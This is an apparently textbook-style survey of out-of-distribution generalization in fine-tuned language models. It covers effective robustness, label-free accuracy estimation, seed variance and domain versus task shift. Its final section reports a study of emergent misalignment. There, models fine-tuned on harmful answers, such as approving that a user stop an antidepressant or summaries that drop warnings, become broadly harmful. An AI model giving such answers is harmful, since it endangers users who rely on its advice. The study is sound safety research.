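The other approach needs no training data from the target. Researchers use many models to estimate what OOD score to expect from a given in-distribution score, then check whether a particular model beats that estimate.

Taori, Dave and colleagues developed this measure with 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They illustrate the problem with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

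They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

where acc_id and acc_ood are its accuracies in and out of distribution. The baseline β(x) is the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model with in-distribution accuracy x. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it out as

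logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Researchers find w and b by fitting a straight line through the logits of the ordinary models' scores. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, is therefore a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%. Researchers use the logit because, in practice, the points lie closer to a straight line on this scale than on the plain one.

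Suppose w = 1 and b = −ln 3, so the shift divides the odds of a right answer by three. Model A's 80% is odds of 4 to 1, which become 4 to 3, or 57%. Model B's 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A's effective robustness is then 18 points and B's is 1 point.

B still gets more of the shifted items right, so Taori and colleagues recommend a second number, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a training method is applied to a model. Effective and relative robustness can conflict. On a test made from video frames, image models trained to resist tiny malicious changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but for one common design this training lowered accuracy on the shifted images by 8.5 points on average. For fine-tuning, relative robustness is the accuracy gain over the base model on the same test.

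### The question-answering study

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues measured the effective robustness of over 350 language models using 16 datasets. The in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 included news articles, school examinations, film plots and medical texts. They fitted the baseline to models that had all their weights fine-tuned on SQuAD, and used the average F1 over the other 15 datasets as the OOD score.

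Many differences between models had little effect on effective robustness. Models from three architecture families fell on the same line when fine-tuned in the same way, and model size had no strong relation to effective robustness. Models fine-tuned with LoRA and other methods that train few weights were neither clearly above nor clearly below the line. Models trained with RXF and FreeLB, two methods designed to improve robustness, also fell on it. These models could differ widely in OOD score, but their SQuAD scores accounted for most of the difference.

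Models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD, including those used without any examples and those using in-context learning, were above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but they did about equally well on the other datasets. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fine-tuning was better on the language taught, but the two methods were almost equal on increasingly distant languages.

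How the model gave its answer also affected its robustness. The usual method at the time added a new layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Models fine-tuned on a few examples with this layer stayed near the common line, while models that wrote out the answer using their existing weights were above it. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that keeping the original way of answering preserves some of the robustness the model had before fine-tuning.

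Two GPT-style models with over a billion weights, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, were especially robust. As the number of SQuAD examples rose from 16 to 1,024, their scores on SQuAD improved but their effective robustness fell.

They may still have improved on the other datasets. For example, the first version of a hypothetical model might score 50% on SQuAD and 40% on the other datasets, and the second version 80% and 60%. Under the baseline above, the expected OOD scores are 25% and 57%, so effective robustness falls from 15 points to 3 while the OOD score rises by 20. Someone choosing a model to use would prefer the second version.

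The fall is still informative, because extra training data doesn't always have this effect. For image models, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing only the size of the training set leaves effective robustness unchanged. The GPT models plausibly differ because they began with broad abilities from pretraining, and more SQuAD examples made them depend more on SQuAD.

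Some of the 15 datasets depart from the average pattern. On a newer set of Wikipedia questions, all the models did nearly as well as on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, models improved less for a given gain on SQuAD than they did on other datasets, and only the largest models used without fine-tuning kept their advantage. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed an F1 of about 70 on SQuAD.

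### Curves that bend

A straight-line baseline is no use if the relation between in-distribution and OOD scores isn't linear. Yuan and colleagues examined this relation on BOSS by varying model size, training steps, amount of data and number of weights trained. They plotted the OOD score against the in-distribution score each time and found three shapes of relation.

The most common pattern was a straight rising line. It appeared for all the pairs in sentiment analysis and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and so on), and for most in toxicity detection. The lines were less steep than the diagonal, so each point gained in distribution came with less than a point gained out of distribution, and the gap widened as models improved.

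In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly with in-distribution scores up to a turning point, then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts that work on SQuAD and only later learn more of the task itself. Some of the bend may come from plotting plain scores instead of logits. The invented baseline above is straight on the logit scale, but it also steepens when plotted as plain scores. Raising the in-distribution score from 50% to 80% adds about 32 points to the OOD score, and raising it from 80% to 95%, half as far, adds 29.

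The third shape is a V, which appeared mainly in NLI. As models improved on MNLI, their scores on the OOD set first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a "distractor task", such as spotting shared words. In their account, middling models get better at the distractor, which lowers their OOD scores, while stronger models learn to rely on it less. Rescaling the axes cannot remove a V. On ANLI, however, scores stayed between about 28% and 38%, with chance at 33%, so all the models that formed the V were doing badly.

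A V-shaped relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores makes predictions of one from the other badly wrong. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% in distribution and 36%, 30% and 36% out of distribution. A line through the first two predicts 24% for the third, which is 12 points too low. A line fitted to all three models' untransformed scores is flat at 34%, so the middle model appears to have an effective robustness of −4 points and the others +2, even though all three may have had the same kind of training for different lengths of time.

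One pair of datasets fitted none of the shapes. Models that did better on Civil Comments, a set of public comments labelled for toxicity, did worse on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by altering such comments to fool a model. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution score would therefore mean choosing one of the worst for AdvCivil.

A test set built from items that one model got wrong can also put a bend in the curve near that model's own accuracy. Taori and colleagues plotted scores on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen this way. Models weaker than the one used to choose the pictures scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply among stronger models.

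### When to trust a fitted baseline

The evidence for a straight-line relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is strongest for image classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found strong correlations between the two across architectures, training set sizes and training durations, though the correlations were weaker for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. For a new pair of language datasets, researchers need to plot the points to check that they fall on a line before relying on it, and they need reference models that score close to the model they are judging.

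The in-distribution test also has to suit every model in the comparison. Shi and colleagues compared image models trained on two collections, ImageNet and YFCC. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, and the ImageNet models did when the test came from YFCC. A model does relatively poorly on a test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its expected OOD score and makes its actual score look high by comparison.

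Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both tests together:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

In a similar comparison between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, this cut the ImageNet models' apparent advantage on one OOD test from 3.9 points to 0.6. The question-answering study may have the same problem, because SQuAD isn't in-distribution for a model that never trained on it. Part of the effective robustness of models used without examples could therefore come from the choice of reference test.

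Pretraining data can move the line too. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied over 6,000 saved versions of language models. Instead of accuracy they used loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the right text. The loss on a test y followed from the loss on general text x by a power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses reachable with that pretraining data, and K and κ are fitted. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially, while changing the model's size, the optimizer settings or even the architecture made little difference. These models were not fine-tuned, but the result suggests caution when comparing fine-tuned models from different developers, because pretraining may be the reason a model is above the line.

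Errors in the training labels can reverse the usual positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label, and tested them where colour was a less reliable clue. When some training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate in distribution were less accurate out of distribution. The positive relation returned when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

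Two papers question what a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy means. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang et al., 2025) found that the correlation can result from pooling different kinds of OOD examples. It used a search method to find coherent subsets of widely used benchmarks in which the correlation breaks down. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that many benchmarks show the correlation because they contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses shortcuts. A strong correlation may therefore show only that the benchmark was too mild to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts.

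Even where the linear relationship holds, it makes OOD tests hard to compare, because any two tests will seem to agree if both follow in-distribution performance. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* removes the influence of in-distribution performance before measuring how much the tests agree.

### Predicting the score without labels

All these measures require correct answers for the target data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed a three-step method for cases where the target data are unlabelled.

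1. Take several models and measure how often each pair gives the same answer, both on in-distribution data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line relating the two rates of agreement.
3. Use the slope and intercept of that line to convert a model's in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of its OOD accuracy.

This method works when accuracy follows nearly the same line as agreement, which it did for a wide range of neural networks. It is harder to apply to fine-tuned models because they often start from the same pretrained weights and may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that, for models fine-tuned from the same weights, the method was reliable only if each model began with a different random output layer. Combining models with different pretraining could also work.

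A less ambitious goal is to rank new domains by how accurate a model is on them. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, had a second model predict which of the first model's answers were wrong. They used the share of predicted errors to rank the first model's accuracy on offensive tweets across 15 American cities and on reviews across 15 product categories. Using large language models as the second model gave better rankings than measuring how far the text had drifted. The rankings were more reliable when the true accuracies were far apart, so the method is least useful for comparing domains with similar accuracy.

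*Operadic consistency* (2026) reports smaller errors with a consistency score computed from a model's own outputs. The researchers related this score to accuracy for eleven models, then used that relationship to predict the accuracy of a twelfth. Across four question-answering datasets, the average error was 3.0 points and the largest was 13.1. Measuring the accuracy of the first eleven models required correct answers for the same dataset, so the method saves labels only when a new model is tested on a dataset already used this way.

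*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that a model's predictions become biased under distribution shift, which makes performance estimates based only on its own outputs less reliable. The paper uses a second, more general model for guidance.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead use a model's internal representations to predict whether each of its answers is right (*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*). In one task, a model says whether an item's price lies between two limits, and the OOD version replaces the dollar sign with a lira sign. They first find where the model represents the result of the comparison. For a new prompt, they copy that internal value into the model's processing of older prompts it got right, and check whether the model then gives the same answer as it gave to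 the new prompt. If it does, the model is probably still using the method that worked before.

When the data had shifted, this method improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods across five tasks. It only works for tasks that someone has analysed in detail, because researchers must already know part of the mechanism.

Calderon and colleagues' results suggest a limit to how well any label-free estimate can predict scores on a new domain. Those scores mostly tracked how hard the domain was for a model trained on it, and the researchers argue that predicting them requires some knowledge of the domain, such as a labelled sample. The sample need not be large, since 400 randomly chosen items give a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way when accuracy is near 75%.

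## Does success on one unseen dataset predict success on another?

Developers who test a fine-tuned model on one new dataset usually also want to know how it will do on data nobody has collected yet. Many researchers test on a single OOD dataset and treat a high score as a sign that the model has learned the task rather than a shortcut. This inference is sound only if models that do well on one unseen dataset tend to do well on others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tested this on NLI, the task with the most OOD test sets.

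### The OPT and OLMo2 study

The researchers used four sizes of OPT, a family of open models that Meta released in 2022, and three sizes of OLMo2, a newer family from the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 32, 64 or 128 sentence pairs from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on the other dataset and six more. RTE is a general NLI set, SciTail comes from science exams, and WNLI tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. HANS, ANLI and PAWS are the adversarial sets described earlier. The researchers removed neutral pairs, so every answer was yes or no and chance accuracy was 50% on every set. They repeated each training run three times and measured accuracy at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

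These are the average accuracies (%) of the largest models after training on 128 SNLI pairs, at the checkpoint that did best on SNLI:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT does well on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT scores 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, and both gaps are much larger than the reported spread between runs. Across the study, every model did badly on at least one test set, though every test set had at least one model that did well on it.

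### How partial correlation works

A model's scores on most NLI sets rise together during fine-tuning, so the study used a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that in-distribution performance predicts.

1. At each checkpoint t, record the in-distribution score s(t) and the score on each OOD set, such as s_A(t) and s_B(t).
2. For each OOD set, fit a curve f that predicts its score from the in-distribution score.
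3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the residual, e_A(t) = s_A(t) − f_A(s(t)).
4. Correlate the residuals of the two sets: ρ(A, B) = corr(e_A, e_B).

The residual is similar to effective robustness, but its baseline comes from checkpoints of the same model instead of other models. The study mainly used flexible curves, but straight lines gave much the same results.

In this invented example with four checkpoints, the predictions come from the best-fitting straight lines:

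| In-distribution score | Score on A | Predicted | Residual | Score on B | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 48 | 50 | −2 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 57 | 55 | +2 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 63 | 65 | −2 |

The raw correlation between scores on A and B is 0.77, because both rise during training. The partial correlation, controlling for in-distribution score, is −1, so whenever the model does better on A than that score predicts, it does worse than predicted on B. Picking the checkpoint with the best residual on A would therefore give one of the worst residuals on B.

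### What the partial correlations showed

The study found no general pattern. Scores on two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations didn't get stronger with model size, and they looked similar whether the models had trained on SNLI or MNLI.

The correlations may differ in sign between models because the models solve NLI in different ways, so a skill that helps one model on two test sets helps another on only one of them. But the signs would also vary if the residuals were mostly noise, which is hard to rule out from this study. Successive checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so three runs provide far fewer independent observations than the number of checkpoints suggests. Two scores that change slowly can have a strong positive or negative correlation by chance. Some of the models had also barely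 learned the task. OLMo2 13B got only 52.6% on SNLI itself after training on 32 SNLI pairs.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, was fine-tuned 1,000 times on one paraphrase dataset, with only chance differences between runs. The 15% of runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on the test set, although both sets came from the same source. A correlation near zero between two test sets therefore doesn't prove that they measure different abilities, because the runs may just have been about equally good.

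The study has other limits. It covers only one task because, the researchers say, other tasks lack enough dedicated OOD test sets. Its checks for whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining were also mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models hadn't memorized the sets outright.

An older study, *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023), ranked six kinds of model on 18 test splits from four datasets. It compared the agreement between rankings from different test sets with the agreement between rankings from the same test set. Most of the splits test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In one dataset, for example, a model has to convert "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions.

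They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two splits rank the models identically and −1 if the order is reversed. On average, τ was 0.22 between different splits and 0.76 between different random seeds of the same split. Ignoring ties, two rankings order a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs the same way, so these averages correspond to about 61% and 88% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings. Chance variation between seeds explains some of the disagreement between splits, but clearly not all of it. Splits of datasets written by people agreed better with each other, with a τ of 0.54. Using the same rule to split two datasets hardly improved their agreement.

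Sun and colleagues did not control for in-distribution performance, and some of their models had no pretraining. But their question is closer to that of a developer choosing between models, who needs to know whether the best model on one test will also be best on the next. The partial correlations, by contrast, describe checkpoints of a single model.

### The same training with different luck

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so running the same training with another seed gives a slightly different model.

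McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66% and averaged 19%.

The original HANS paper reported 0% for BERT on those pairs, but another seed could have produced a model that got most of them right. Other HANS results were stable. On passive sentences, where the shortcut also gives the wrong answer, no run got more than 4%. A single run can therefore be representative for one kind of sentence and badly misleading for another.

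McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that chance determines which one a model reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that supports this, in which models that handled word overlap well and those that relied on it as a shortcut lay in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them.

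The way a test set is built also affects how much its score varies. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, split the variance of accuracy across seeds into two parts. If C_i is 1 when the model gets item i right and 0 otherwise, then for N items

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) · Σ Var(C_i) + (2/N²) · Σ Cov(C_i, C_j), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

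Some of the variation in a model's score across seeds comes from answers that change independently, and this part shrinks as the test set grows. The rest comes from answers that change together. For BERT, the standard deviation across ten seeds was 0.24 points on MNLI and 1.51 on HANS. If the HANS answers had changed independently, it would have been only 0.10. HANS items come from templates, so a change in how the model handles one sentence pattern changes hundreds of answers at once. Adding more items from the same templates would barely make the score more reliable.

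McCoy and colleagues started all 100 of their models from the same pretrained BERT, and guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested this with 278 small models that differed only in their pretraining seed. In pretraining, the models learned about an artificial world from statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them. Fine-tuning then taught them to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the OOD test mixed the two groups.

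The models' pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band, and their median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 89%. Their OOD accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, even though Yang and Park used each model's best score from fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned seven of the models 14 times each. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models with middling OOD scores.

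These are toy models, but Yang and Park saw some of the same variation in Pythia, a family of real language models with ten public pretraining runs at each of two small sizes. They taught the models invented facts and tested whether the models could combine two of those facts. Accuracy ranged across runs from 21% to 32% at the smaller size and from 30% to 54% at the larger. A developer who has already chosen a base model can ignore this variation, but it matters for any claim that one training method generalizes better than another, and repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't measure it.

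### Changes during a single run

A model's OOD accuracy can also swing widely as it trains. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found that some OPT models' accuracy on HANS changed dramatically after about 75 training steps. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* found the same large swings in OPT, but OLMo2's OOD scores were fairly stable. Neither study explains the difference, but OLMo2's results show that fine-tuning on a few examples doesn't always make OOD accuracy unstable.

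When scores vary between checkpoints, the result depends on which checkpoint the researcher reports. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT on 16 examples and compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint. When they picked the one with the best in-distribution score, only the largest models did well out of distribution, but smaller models also did well when they picked the one with the best out-of-distribution score. This second method shows what a model could do, but it exaggerates what a user would get, because it uses the same items to choose the checkpoint and to score it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) confirms that reusing items in this way can overstate gains. Its mathematics experiments left it unclear whether choosing a checkpoint was better than keeping the last one.

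A small separate OOD sample may be enough for choosing a checkpoint. In Mosbach and colleagues' test with OPT 13B, accuracy on 50 random OOD examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set during training. The correlation was probably this high because accuracy varied widely. Fifty examples would not distinguish two checkpoints that differ by a few points.

### How many runs and test sets are enough?

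The number of runs depends on how much the score varies between seeds and on the size of the difference that matters. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a standard formula for comparing two training methods:

n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ)²

Here n is the number of runs per method, σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. With this many runs, a test at the 5% level will detect the difference 90% of the time. Applied to the spreads reported above for BERT, and to one from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, it gives:

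| Test | σ (points) | Δ (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.24 | 1 | 2 |
| HANS, overall | 1.5 | 2 | 12 |
| HANS, word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails | 12 | 10 | 31 |
| Greek reasoning benchmark | 4.4 | 6.3 | 11 |

The Greek result shows that large recent models can also vary a lot between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights three times, changing only the seed, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The benchmark wasn't designed as an OOD test. The 68.7% run left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, so formatting may explain part of its lower score.

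Three runs are also too few to measure σ. The 95% interval for σ on the Greek benchmark is 2.3 to 27.7 points. Ten runs with the same standard deviation would narrow it to 3.0 to 8.0 points. Researchers also can't safely borrow a figure from another study. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated that comparisons of speech models needed from 1 to 94 runs, depending on the measure and the size of the difference.

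An average across runs can also hide a mixture of successes and failures, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found in small models learning addition. Reporting how many runs succeeded and how well those runs did is then more informative. If one run in three fails, a researcher who does three runs has about a 30% chance of seeing no failures.

More runs make the score on one test set more reliable, but they don't show that the result holds on others. None of these studies gives a minimum number of test sets, but a sign test suggests one. If two methods were equally good and the test sets were independent, one of them would win on all five of five sets with probability 1 in 16. For six sets the probability is 1 in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Six is therefore a reasonable minimum for a claim about unseen data in general, and it is enough only if the same method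 wins on every set. In the table of OPT and OLMo2 scores, OLMo2 wins on five of the seven OOD sets, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time.

The six sets also have to differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 between BERT's scores on SNLI and MNLI during training, so testing on both gives little more evidence than testing on one. Supporting a claim about a training method also requires more than one base model, because the relation between test sets changes with the model. If the claim is only about a single named dataset, that dataset and enough runs are sufficient.

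## Which matters more, the subject of a text or its form and task?

A varied collection of test sets can show whether a fine-tuned model generalizes, but not which kind of difference from the training data lowers its score. Suppose a model has learned to answer patients' questions about medicine. Giving it questions about tax would change the subject, giving it doctors' notes would change the form, and having it write summaries would change the task. Researchers often call any of these a change of domain, so two studies of "domain shift" may have measured different things.

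### What "domain" combines

If a developer fine-tunes a model to summarize CNN's reports on soccer, the test data can differ in at least five ways.

| Property | What it covers | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject matter | CNN's reports on crime |
| Style | The habits of one source or author | The New York Times's reports on soccer |
| Genre | The purpose and type of text | Forum posts about soccer |
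| Textual structure | Length, format, parts and their order | The same reports, split into sections with headings |
| Task | What the model has to do with the text | Answering questions about the reports |

Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, tested whether people can recognize genre and topic from the text alone. Three people labelled each item from a collection with 11 genres. Their agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. Agreement on ten broad topics was 0.52 for both. All three annotators took "Is that all that's left?" for conversation, though it came from a work of fiction. A dataset of single sentences may therefore be labelled with a genre that neither a person nor a model could detect.

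The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) also counts a text's source, or provenance, as part of its domain, but notes that knowing the source may not help a translation model unless it corresponds to a topic or genre.

Genre and textual structure are harder to separate, because a genre usually has its own layout. A recipe, for example, lists its ingredients before its steps. To find out which of the two affects a model, researchers would have to change a text's layout without changing its purpose, as with the news reports with headings.

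### Genre, style and topic in summarization

In *DomainSum*, Yuan and Zhang (2024) compared changes of genre, style and topic on one task, summarization. Their five genres are news, biomedical papers, Reddit posts, chat dialogues and how-to guides. For style, they used articles from five American news publishers. For topic, they sorted CNN's articles by subject with a statistical model, kept five subjects (soccer, crime, family, media and law), and removed poorly matched articles by hand.

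At each level, they fine-tuned two models, BART (an older model often used for summarization) and Llama 3.1 8B, on one domain and tested them on the other four. The main score was ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Moving from news to other genres hurt performance most, changing the publisher hurt it less, and changing the topic had the least effect.

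The design makes this order likely, because each broader shift includes the narrower ones. A soccer article and a crime article from CNN share a publisher and a genre, so little besides the topic changes. A Reddit post differs from a CNN article in genre, style, topic and length, and its reference summary is of a different kind, the "TL;DR" line written by the poster. Yuan and Zhang also define genre shift to include changes of format and structure. Their result therefore shows that generalizing is harder when everything changes than when only the topic does, but it doesn't show that purpose matters more than layout.

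The targets also differ in difficulty. When BART was trained and tested on the same topic, its ROUGE score was between 27.6 and 31.5 for all five topics. When it was trained and tested on the same publisher, its score ranged from 20.1 for the Washington Post to 55.1 for Fox News. A model trained on CNN could therefore score more than 20 points lower on the Washington Post than on CNN just because the Washington Post is a harder target.

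The finding about topic agrees with the small drops that Calderon and colleagues measured when the topic changed in sentiment analysis and NLI. But texts about soccer and crime from one news outlet are fairly similar, and generalizing from soccer to cardiology might be harder.

### Transfer has a direction

A model may transfer well from one kind of text to another but badly in reverse. Similarity scores like those used to build BOSS cannot predict this, because they are the same in both directions.

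Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *C-HAT-Bench*, fine-tuned a detector of AI-written Chinese text on one of five domains at a time (news, law, questions and answers, encyclopedia articles or literature) and tested it on the other four. After training on news, the detector averaged 87.45%, with every score between 86.1% and 88.6%. After training on questions and answers, it averaged 79.9% and scored only 61.8% on law.

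Law accounts for nearly all of that gap. On the other three domains, the detector trained on questions and answers averaged about 86%. Yang and colleagues also tested 17 ready-made detectors, which typically separated human from machine text best in law. The failure therefore seems specific to training on questions and answers and then testing on law.

One suggested explanation is that news is varied enough to teach general cues, while the question-and-answer training set teaches patterns tied to its format. This is plausible but untested. Each domain comes from a different dataset, so subject, genre and source change together.

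Accuracy also differed depending on whether literature was the source or the target. Detectors trained elsewhere averaged 78.2% on literature, the lowest average for any target, but a detector trained on literature averaged 85.4% elsewhere. All these accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers used each test's own labels to set the detector's cut-off for that test.

*Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in sentiment analysis. Models trained on reviews did badly on tweets. When the training mix included tweets, models scored slightly higher on Amazon reviews than on their own training domains. According to the paper, a varied mix makes a model rely on signs of sentiment that work everywhere. The paper also notes that noisy tweets lower the score on the training domains, which by itself makes transfer to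 reviews look better.

### Classification and generation

The task can affect how well a model transfers to new data. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B (2023) on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of five tasks, then compared the fine-tuned model with the base model on other datasets for the same task.

| Task | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Result against the base model |
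|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp | About equal at best |
| Paraphrase detection | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| NLI | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Better |
| Summarization | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | Worse |
| Question generation | SocialQA | TweetQA, SciQA | Worse |

The base model often had solved examples in its prompt, since it could hardly do the generation tasks without them. Adding such examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt didn't close the gap in generation.

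Yang and colleagues explain the contrast by the output space, the set of answers a model might have to give. Sentiment classification has the same two answers, "positive" and "negative", for books and for restaurants, so a new dataset changes only the input. In summarization the answer is a whole text, and the kind of summary required differs between datasets, so p(y | x) changes along with the inputs. XSum's summaries are single sentences, while those of CNN/DailyMail are several sentences of highlights. A model that has learned to stop after one sentence will do badly on CNN/DailyMail even if it has understood the article.

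The scoring probably widened the contrast. For classification, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model couldn't be penalized for answering in the wrong form. For generation, they used ROUGE-L, which rewards long matching sequences of words and so depends on length and phrasing. Some of the drop in generation scores may therefore come from models departing from the expected format rather than losing the ability to summarize.

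The output space mattered even more when the task changed. Models fine-tuned on classification scored almost zero on generation because they mostly wrote labels instead of summaries or questions. At least part of this failure came from the form of the prompt. All the prompts began with the same three hash signs, which may have cued the models to write labels. When the researchers gave each task a different opening, the model trained on Amazon reviews began to produce summaries, though it still failed at writing questions.

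Putting one or two solved examples into each training prompt helped with generation. On PeerRead, a set of scientific papers, the model trained this way on XSum even beat the base model. Its weights also moved about 20% less from their original values than they did in ordinary fine-tuning. The method didn't help with classification, perhaps because the model could copy a label from the examples. These results come from one model, and Yang and colleagues say the reasons for the contrast haven't been examined enough.

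### A grid of domains and tasks

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied subject and task separately in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They measured emergent misalignment rather than accuracy. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

They crossed three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks, using "domain" to mean only the topic. In the advice task, a user describes a situation and asks what to do. In tutoring, the user asks for an explanation of how something works. In critique, the user supplies a text, such as a forum post, and asks for an opinion of it. In summarization, the user supplies a short passage to be summarized.

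Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts, with a harmless and a harmful answer to each. In one medical advice example, a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant. The harmless answer refers the user to the prescribing doctor, while the harmful one approves of stopping. A harmful summary leaves out the passage's warnings.

Askin and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune separate copies of Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on the harmful answers from each combination. They tested each copy on all 12 combinations and on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether it was safe, truthful and helpful) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. On a sample of 400 answers, these judgments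 matched a person's labels 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

Misalignment was usually most common when the test task matched the training task. Changing the domain made much less difference. The pattern was similar for all three models. Training on advice strongly affected tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

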